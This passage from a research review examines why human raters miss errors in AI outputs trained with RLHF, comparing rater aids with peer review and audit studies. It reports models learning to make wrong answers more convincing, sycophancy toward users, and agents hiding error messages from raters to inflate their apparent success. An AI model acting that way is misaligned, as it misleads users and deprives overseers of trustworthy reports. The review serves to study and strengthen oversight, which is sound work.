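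Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three training set-ups and didn't repeat the human study. Their evidence on programming is also weaker. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit might have encouraged the dense, hard-to-read code that confused raters, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

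The original team replied that the flaws in the rewards were deliberate, meant to simulate poor supervision, and that they had never told the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They said that shortening texts is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They had withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long text either, and judges in earlier debate experiments hadn't seen the whole story.

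This reply is only partly convincing. The paper didn't mention these choices, so readers would naturally assume that "standard RLHF" meant the model could read the passages it was asked about. The judges in the debate experiments also had help that the reward model lacked, such as quotations that software had checked against the story. A person with three minutes has some chance of finding the relevant paragraph, while the reward model had none. But the team is right that a reward can have serious flaws even when nobody intends to produce a deceptive model.

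The reading model had learned to satisfy a judge that didn't have the story, but its arguments still misled people who had the story in front of them. Training a model to give plausible answers can therefore make those answers harder for a better-informed rater to reject. This could matter when the model often can't find the right answer and the reward can't detect a wrong one, for instance on questions that depend on documents unavailable to both the model and whatever assigns the reward. The study doesn't establish how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, or how large it is.

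The corrected experiment does not show that the effect disappears either, because nobody has measured how raters respond to the corrected model's answers. A model can be right more often while its remaining errors become more convincing. Suppose raters had accepted the corrected model's wrong answers at the rates Wen and colleagues found for the same reward, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after. Since 51% of its answers were wrong before training and 28% after, raters would have accepted a wrong answer on about 24% of questions before and 20% after. Users would be slightly better off overall, but raters would be much less able to find the remaining errors.

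### Confidence, agreement and volume

Even without the disputed experiment, there is evidence that raters reward qualities other than correctness, including confidence. In the experiment on tone described earlier, Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers' marks for quality correlated at 0.68 with how assertive they thought an answer was. When the researchers told models to sound cautious and uncertain, the crowdworkers marked more factual errors than in ordinary answers, while the researchers found fewer. This suggests that the crowdworkers didn't prefer assertive answers only because those answers were better. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Training on the crowdworkers' marks would have pushed a model away from the more accurate style.

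Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from the company Cohere when their answers received the same quality score. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the Cohere model had also learned from human ratings, though by a different method, and the two models differed in other ways.

Raters may also reward answers that agree with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic collected to train helpful models. They used GPT-4 to describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, then estimated how each feature affected the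 rater's choice.

Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer the rater preferred. But no single feature changed the probability of preference by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers selected answers with the reward model used for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They then preceded each answer with a conversation in which the user asked explicitly for the truth. This request was in effect a very short rubric for an automatic judge, and with it the same reward model selected more truthful answers.

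In another part of the study, people generally preferred truthful answers but sometimes chose a well-written answer that confirmed a mistaken belief. Wen and colleagues note that for this part the researchers had explicitly told a model to deceive people, so it doesn't show how persuasive such answers would be after ordinary training.

A more recent paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), suggests that the problem is less general than it first appeared. It re-examined three sets of preference data, including Anthropic's, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Preferring an answer that agrees with a correct user isn't a mistake, so counting all agreement as sycophancy would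 exaggerate the problem.

The quantity of information can also persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, including champion debaters. Participants in Britain gave their view on a policy before and after discussing it by text. The AI systems, which included recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, shifted views by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

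The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who received extra coaching.

Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to recognise false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with how much participants thought their partner had lied or made things up.

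The participants were discussing their political opinions, and nobody had asked them to check for errors. A rater looking for mistakes would probably notice more of them, but a rater with three minutes for an answer that contains 37 claims has only about five seconds to check each one. The effect on participants' opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months, but this would not protect raters, who record their verdicts within minutes.

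### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters miss some errors because the evidence isn't on their screen. This is more likely when models act as agents, for instance by installing software or editing files, and the rater sees only a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF rewards in this situation.

In their model, raters see some observations, form a belief about what really happened, and prefer the behaviour with the higher expected value under that belief. Training therefore maximises the value that raters believe they are getting. For any behaviour,

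believed value − true value = overestimation − underestimation,

where each term is an average over many tasks. Overestimation is how much raters overvalue results that were worse than they looked, and underestimation is how much they undervalue results that were better than they looked.

Suppose an agent installs programs and succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0. If the log shows an error message, the rater knows that the installation failed. If the log is clean, the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that it worked. The agent could show its errors, hide them, or show them and also follow each success with a long demonstration that the program works. The demonstration removes the rater's doubt, but the time spent reading it lowers the value of the success by 0.05.

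| Behaviour | True value | Believed value | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Shows errors and demonstrates successes at length | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Hides errors | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Training would favour hiding errors, because raters would mistake every failure for a probable success. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, a term that describes the effect on the rater's belief and doesn't require intent from the agent. If the developer made it impossible to hide errors, training would favour the long demonstrations, even though they have the lowest true value of the three. The researchers call this overjustification, meaning that the agent sacrifices real value to make its good work more visible.

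They prove that at least one of these two problems must occur whenever training finds the behaviour that raters value most and that behaviour isn't truly the best. Compared with the best behaviour, the one that training finds has a believed value at least as high and a lower true value, so the left side of the equation is larger. The right side must be larger too, so overestimation has risen, underestimation has fallen, or both.

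The result assumes that raters' beliefs stay fixed, while real raters might learn to distrust clean logs. It also assumes that training finds the behaviour with the highest believed value, which it may not. But it suggests judging any aid by whether it lets the rater see something that the model could otherwise hide. A critic that reads only the same clean log has no better evidence than the rater, but one that reruns the installation will discover the failure, so the model no longer gains by hiding the message.

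### What aids can do about it

Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that most research on assisting raters hadn't tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors. They named the OpenAI summary study as an exception because it used deliberately misleading summaries. But the people who wrote those summaries tried to hide flaws without knowing exactly what raters would overlook. During RLHF, a model can produce thousands of answers, and training reinforces the ones that win raters' approval.

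OpenAI's check of "flawless" ChatGPT answers, described earlier, is more relevant here because ChatGPT was trained with RLHF. But it didn't include answers from before RLHF, so it can't show whether that training made errors harder for the critic to find.

Raters would probably need different aids to catch the different tricks that Wen and colleagues describe. A text search can expose an invented quotation, but it will confirm a real one that the model has used misleadingly. To catch a misleading quotation, the rater needs a critic that has read the whole passage. A critic that runs more demanding tests could catch programs that work only in easy cases. Subtle faults in reasoning may be the hardest to catch, because they could also fool the critic.

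The selection effect begins again with any aid if developers train on the aided ratings. Suppose that training removes every error that raters catch with the first aid in the opening example. That leaves 40 of the 100 wrong answers, nearly all of them subtle, and raters with the same aid would catch only about 12 of those. Training with the second aid also leaves 40, but raters with that aid would catch 20 of them. A fixed rubric is especially vulnerable to this effect, because an error that none of its items covers never lowers the score. The critic can have a similar problem if its training rewards critiques that people find convincing.

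Automatic detection may not solve this either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. An earlier probe of this kind had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model deliberately trained to misbehave, but the method did little better than guessing on the wrong programs from Wen and colleagues' model. As with planted errors, success on deliberately created misbehaviour didn't carry over to errors that arose in training.

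Developers can keep some of their checks out of training. Wen and colleagues could tell that their model's programs had become more convincing without becoming more correct, because the reward used only two of the official tests for each problem. They could measure correctness with the rest, which the model had not been trained to pass. For prose, developers could similarly have specialists check a small sample of approved answers without a time limit, and never use those verdicts as a reward.

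## Which gains resemble those of peer review and auditing, and where does the comparison fail?

In peer review, researchers assess a manuscript in their field before a journal decides whether to publish it. In an audit, outside accountants check a company's financial statements. Researchers have tried giving reviewers and auditors checklists, training and instructions to be more suspicious, and some planted errors to measure the results. Developers could learn a lot from this work if people who rate AI outputs respond to such help in the same way. But people made the errors in those experiments, and no training process had selected those errors for getting past a reviewer.

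### What journal reviewers find, and what training adds

In 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, was about to publish. The 221 reviewers who returned a report found an average of two. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. The same year, Baxt and colleagues put 10 major and 13 minor errors into a manuscript and sent it to 262 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The reviewers missed two-thirds of the major errors, and about 7% recommended accepting the paper.

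*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) tested whether training helps reviewers do better. The study recruited 609 BMJ reviewers to assess three manuscripts, several months apart. Each manuscript was a disguised version of a published medical trial, with nine major and five minor errors added. After the first manuscript, one group attended a one-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a trial. Another group received the same material to study at home, and a third had no training.

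| | No training | Studied at home | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second manuscript, of nine | 2.13 (24%) | 3.14 (35%) | 2.96 (33%) |
| Major errors found in the third manuscript, of nine | 2.71 (30%) | 3.37 (37%) | 3.18 (35%) |
| Recommended rejecting the second manuscript | 76% | 92% | 84% |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second manuscript. The differences on the third were smaller and not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' initial performance. The gap narrowed because untrained reviewers found more errors than before, while trained reviewers did no worse. The untrained reviewers may have improved through practice, or the third manuscript may have been easier.

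Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, which was the right decision because every manuscript was bad. But reviewers who had only become more willing to reject papers would have done just as well on this measure. The experiment included no sound papers, so it can't show how trained reviewers would treat one.

The error counts may understate what reviewers noticed, since some could have stopped listing errors once they had enough to condemn a paper. But this can't fully explain the counts, because reviewers who did not reject the papers found even fewer errors than those who did. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports this in a later analysis of the same trial. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns participants to groups. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper noticed it, compared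 with fewer than 40% of the others.

Two later reviews add little about detection. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review by an organisation that assesses medical research, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones 2.7. These figures come from a single trial with 418 reviewers and match those for the third BMJ manuscript, so this appears to be the same experiment. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 review, pooled four trials and found that training had no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, although results varied a lot between trials. Quality ratings are only a partial guide to how well reviewers catch errors. Among 124 people who reviewed a fictitious manuscript, editors' average ratings of their reviews correlated at 0.53 with the number of flaws the reviewers reported.

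Much longer training might help more than a workshop. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. Likewise, in the translation study by Freitag and colleagues, professional skill seemed to account for most of the improvement over the crowd. But people who choose careers that require years of training may have been more careful to begin with.

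### Checklists in journals and audits

A checklist can produce a far larger gain than training if only the flaws on the list are counted. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) tested an online tool called COBPeer on 119 reports of medical trials. Reviewers use the tool to check whether a manuscript gives particular details, such as how the researchers randomised patients and what harms occurred. They also compare the trial's main outcome with the one registered in advance, because researchers sometimes switch to one that gave a better result.

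The tool's users had never reviewed a trial before. Each completed a training module and assessed one manuscript, with instructions to take no more than 30 minutes. The researchers compared their answers with the comments the journals' own reviewers had already made on the same manuscripts. Pairs of experienced reviewers determined the correct answers. The researchers did not plant any of the flaws.

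| | Journals' reviewers | Newcomers with the checklist tool |
|---|---|---|
| Incompletely reported items detected | 20% | 86% |
| Complete items wrongly flagged | 23% | 39% |
| Switched main outcomes detected | 11% | 61% |
| Switches reported where there were none | 2% | 23% |
| Areas judged correctly, of nine | 5.03 | 6.39 |

If 40 of 100 items were incomplete, roughly the share these figures imply, the journals' reviewers would catch 8 of them and raise 14 false alarms, while the tool's users would catch 34 and raise 23. The journals' reviewers flagged complete items slightly more often than incomplete ones, so their comments didn't help distinguish the two. These figures may understate what the reviewers noticed, because nobody had asked them to judge every item. A reviewer may have seen that a detail was missing and decided that other problems mattered more.

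The newcomers were also trained to apply the checklist and had only one narrow task, so the checklist alone may not account for the gain.

Cochrane reports two trials, covering 421 manuscripts, in which journals emailed reviewers reminders to check the items on reporting checklists. The share of items adequately reported rose by only two percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trials measured how complete the papers were, not what reviewers noticed, but they suggest that pointing people to a checklist does much less than making them answer every question on it.

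Auditors use checklists of warning signs of fraud, known as "red flags", though Pincus (1989) found that only half of the auditors she surveyed used them. The lists may even make auditors less suspicious. Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors the details of a real fraud that the US financial regulator had acted on. Auditors with a standard risk checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than auditors without one. The researchers also gave some auditors a standard programme of audit procedures. These auditors designed less effective plans for investigating the fraud, measured against a benchmark validated by experts, than auditors who started without a programme.

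One possible reason is dilution, a bias in which irrelevant information weakens the effect of relevant information. In another experiment, auditors who used a decision aid showed more dilution than those who judged unaided, even when the risk of fraud was high. An auditor who answers "no" to twenty questions and "yes" to two may be reassured, although the two could be decisive. Similarly, the dangerous answer in the paracetamol example earned most of its points on harmless items.

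Asare and Wright's experiment has the same gap as the BMJ trial, but here it could bias the result in the opposite direction. All the auditors assessed a fraudulent company, so a checklist that lowered every fraud-risk rating would look harmful, even though it might also reduce false alarms about honest companies.

### Telling people to be suspicious

People given only a general instruction to look for errors can miss most of them. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to search the tables and figures of one published heart study for discrepancies, defined as pairs of statements that could not both be true. For example, the article reported that 18.1% of a group of 200 patients had a condition, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group.

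The article contained 39 naturally occurring discrepancies. Readers missed 95.3% of them, and 62% of readers found none. Participants who had published research and spent at least the typical 20 minutes on the task did only a little better, finding 11.5%.

Many readers had not done what the researchers asked. When questioned afterwards, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the article's main tables. Others had compared the patient groups or considered what conclusions the results supported, which is how researchers normally read a paper. The people overseeing an AI grader in Faas and colleagues' workshops had also returned to old habits. Cole and colleagues did not test a group without the instruction, so the instruction may still have helped, but a gain from an even lower starting point would have little practical value.

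Auditors seem to do better when an instruction also tells them what to look for. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations* starts from the idea that finding fraud requires strategic thinking. In this experiment, auditors identified more relevant risks when a prompt had them link warning signs to what the company's managers were trying to achieve. In another experiment, researchers told auditors that negative emotion in a company's narratives can be a sign of deception. These auditors described warning signs more fully for companies that had committed fraud, and more accurately marked the sentences related to the fraud.

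Audit teams also brainstorm about how a fraud might have happened, because the US auditing standard SAS No. 99 includes group brainstorming. *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment* (Alon and Dwyer, 2010) describes an experiment on how this affects the use of decision aids, in which people assessed fraud risk either in groups or alone. A discussion might bring up risks that a checklist omits, or it might fix everyone's attention on the first plausible idea. Raters of AI outputs usually work alone. None of the experiments described earlier had a group of raters list an answer's likely faults before reading it, so whether brainstorming would help them is untested.

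### An AI that gave reviewers feedback

A trial at the machine-learning conference ICLR tested AI assistance in peer review. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected half of the conference's roughly 45,000 reviews to receive feedback from a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system read the paper and the review, and could suggest making a vague criticism more specific, point out a passage that might answer the reviewer's question, or suggest rewording an unprofessional remark.

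Reviewers received the feedback privately about an hour after submitting a review and could ignore it. Of those who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Reviews selected for feedback grew by an average of 14 words more than those in the control group, and reviewers who made changes after receiving it added an average of 80 words. Two AI researchers compared 100 updated reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had chosen these reviews from cases where the reviewer had adopted most of the feedback.

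None of these results measure how many errors reviewers found. The researchers designed the system to improve the points a reviewer had already made, not to suggest new ones, so a reviewer who had missed a faulty proof could have followed every suggestion and still missed it. The system came closest to correcting reviewers' mistakes when it pointed out that they had misunderstood the paper, but it seldom did this because it had to be certain and supply a quotation.

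The trial shows that busy reviewers will act on optional advice from an AI. It's less clear that the content of the advice caused all of the changes, because the control group received no message, and some reviewers might have improved their work after any reminder to reread it.

### The results side by side

The table compares these results with the closest experiments on AI outputs and with the code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, which used programs written by people.

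| Study and work checked | Aid | Errors found without and with the aid | False alarms | Who made the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues: medical trial reports | Short training | 24% → 33–35% | Not measured, no sound papers | Researchers planted them |
| Chauvin and colleagues: medical trial reports | Checklist tool and training | 20% → 86% of listed items | 23% → 39% | The papers' authors |
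| Cole and colleagues: one heart study | Instruction to find discrepancies | 4.7% with the instruction, no comparison group | Not measured | The paper's authors |
| Asare and Wright: one company's fraud case | Risk checklist | Rated the risk lower with the checklist | Not measured, no honest company | The company |
| Thakkar and colleagues: conference papers | AI feedback on the review | Not measured | Not measured | The papers' authors |
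| Saunders and colleagues: misleading summaries | Model-written critiques | 27% → 45% | Invalid flaws per summary: about 0.23 → 0.39 | Contractors planted them |
| Tufano and colleagues: programs | ChatGPT's review | 50% → 50% | Not measured | Researchers planted them |
| Tufano and colleagues: programs | Complete, correct review | 50% → usually 100% | Not measured | Researchers planted them |
| Huang and colleagues: claims in AI research reports | AI agent's verdict and reasons | 60.8% → 80.4% of claims judged correctly | Not separated from misses | Researchers planted most of them |

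Raters working without assistance resemble journal reviewers in how few errors they find. Journal reviewers found about a quarter to a third of the major errors planted in manuscripts, and raters found a similar share of the flaws hidden in summaries. The figures are close partly by coincidence, because whoever plants an error decides how hard it is to find. But journal reviewers are qualified and have agreed to look for problems, and they still miss most of them, so it would be a mistake to blame missed errors in AI outputs mainly on careless or unskilled crowdworkers.

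Checklists help with the items they list, at least in peer review, but the resemblance to AI rating is weak. RubricBench measured how well people matched recorded preferences, and no experiment on AI outputs has counted how many known errors people catch with and without a rubric. The evidence that checklists narrow attention is weak in every field. Chauvin and colleagues counted only flaws on the list, so their study could not show whether the newcomers missed others. Asare and Wright's auditors may have overlooked signs that the checklist omitted, or they may have seen everything and given more weight to the reassuring answers.

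General training and instructions have modest effects in peer review. Whether they have similar effects in AI rating is untested. Developers commonly train their raters, but none of the studies covered earlier randomly assigned some raters to go without training and then compared how many known errors each group caught. The effect of telling raters to find flaws is also untested.

Pointing to a specific flaw should help more than general advice, and the results with Tufano and colleagues' complete review support this. But the resemblance between the two fields is weak here. None of the journal trials above gave reviewers a note about a possible flaw in the manuscript and measured whether they caught it, and the auditors in the emotion experiment had learned a general cue, not the location of a fraud.

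The numbers also don't show that pointers work better than training. The gain from critiques in the summary experiment could plausibly be from 4 to 32 percentage points. Studying at home raised reviewers' detection by about 11 points, with a range of 7 to 15. These ranges overlap, and the tasks were very different.

### Authors who adapt to their checkers

RLHF can do something close to repeatedly revising a model's errors until raters stop noticing them. The errors planted in manuscripts did not go through this process, so gains measured on them may not carry over to model outputs.

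A sceptic could reply that human authors adapt too, since researchers learn what reviewers like and fraudsters learn what auditors check. A manager who knows that auditors always confirm the largest invoices can hide fraud in small ones. This may be one reason standard audit programmes do poorly. Asare and Wright conclude that auditors need more strategic reasoning when the risk of fraud is high.

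Some people deceive peer review instead of improving their work. *Fooled by a fake peer review* (Braun, 2016) reports that an agency of fake reviewers fooled the editor of the *British Journal of Clinical Pharmacology*, and the journal had to retract an article containing grave errors. One fake reviewer congratulated the authors and questioned only how they had written a statistical result.

The reply is right that adaptation isn't unique to AI, which makes fraud a better comparison than errors planted in manuscripts. But a person gets far less feedback than a model in training. Suppose one wrong answer in a thousand has wording that always gets past reviewers. Someone who makes ten attempts has about a 1% chance of ever using that wording. A training run that scores 10,000 wrong answers will include about ten that use it and will reinforce each one. This can also happen without any intention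 to deceive, whereas a fraudster has to decide to commit fraud and risk punishment.

Audit experiments are also a limited guide to persuasive errors. Asare and Wright used a fraud that the regulator had uncovered. Such experiments can't include frauds that fooled everyone, just as OpenAI's test on natural bugs couldn't include bugs that everyone misses.

### Whether a second reviewer is independent

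Developers often have a model criticise answers from its own model family, whose blind spots it may share, whereas journals don't ask authors to review their own papers.

People also tend to miss the same errors as one another. In the experiment by Cole and colleagues, the heart study implied that one patient had a score of −24.8 on a heart-failure severity scale that has no negative values. All 260 readers missed it. If every discrepancy had been equally easy to find and readers had missed them independently, the chance of all 260 missing a given one would have been roughly 1 in 250,000. The BMJ reviewers also found the same error most often in all three manuscripts. Another human reviewer will therefore catch fewer new errors than we would expect if reviewers missed errors independently.

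The comparison with peer review fails here as a matter of degree. An editor who worries about a paper's statistics can send it to a statistician, whose training differs from the author's in a known way. A developer who chooses a critic model from another company can't be sure how its training differs from that of the model it checks. No study has measured this difference by having human reviewers and model critics check the same naturally occurring errors.

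### Time, reputation and the right of reply

Journal reviewers have much more time than most people who rate AI outputs. Those in the BMJ trial spent nearly two hours on a manuscript, while the raters in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment had three minutes per answer. Even with that time, the BMJ reviewers missed about two-thirds or more of the major errors. In the heart-study experiment, the correlation between time spent and discrepancies found was only 0.22. More time would probably help raters who can't finish reading an answer, but it doesn't seem to make people find most of the errors.

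Developers can't copy a process in which several experts read everything, because there is too much to review, but they could use one on a sample. If people spent two hours on each of the 100,000 sets of changes that OpenAI's code reviewer was handling a day, reviewing them all would take 25,000 people working eight hours a day. By comparison, the ICLR system took about a minute and cost around 50 cents per review.

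Reputation may affect error-catching less than one would expect. Godlee and colleagues asked some reviewers to sign their reports and hid the authors' identities from others. Neither change affected how many errors reviewers found, with group averages between 1.7 and 2.1. Hiding the authors' names halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection, so knowing who wrote a paper can affect the verdict without affecting detection. An author's fear of retraction or a manager's fear of prison could still reduce the number of errors that reach a reviewer, but a model has no career to lose and so lacks this deterrent.

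Authors can also answer their reviewers. ICLR allows about three weeks for this, and in the 2025 trial about 31% of reviewers then changed at least one score. Replies let a journal or conference correct false alarms before it decides. In RLHF, the rater's judgement usually goes into training without anyone defending the answer. A checklist that wrongly flags 39% of complete items may be tolerable at a journal, where the author can point to the sentence the reviewer overlooked. It would do more harm if developers trained a model directly on those flags.
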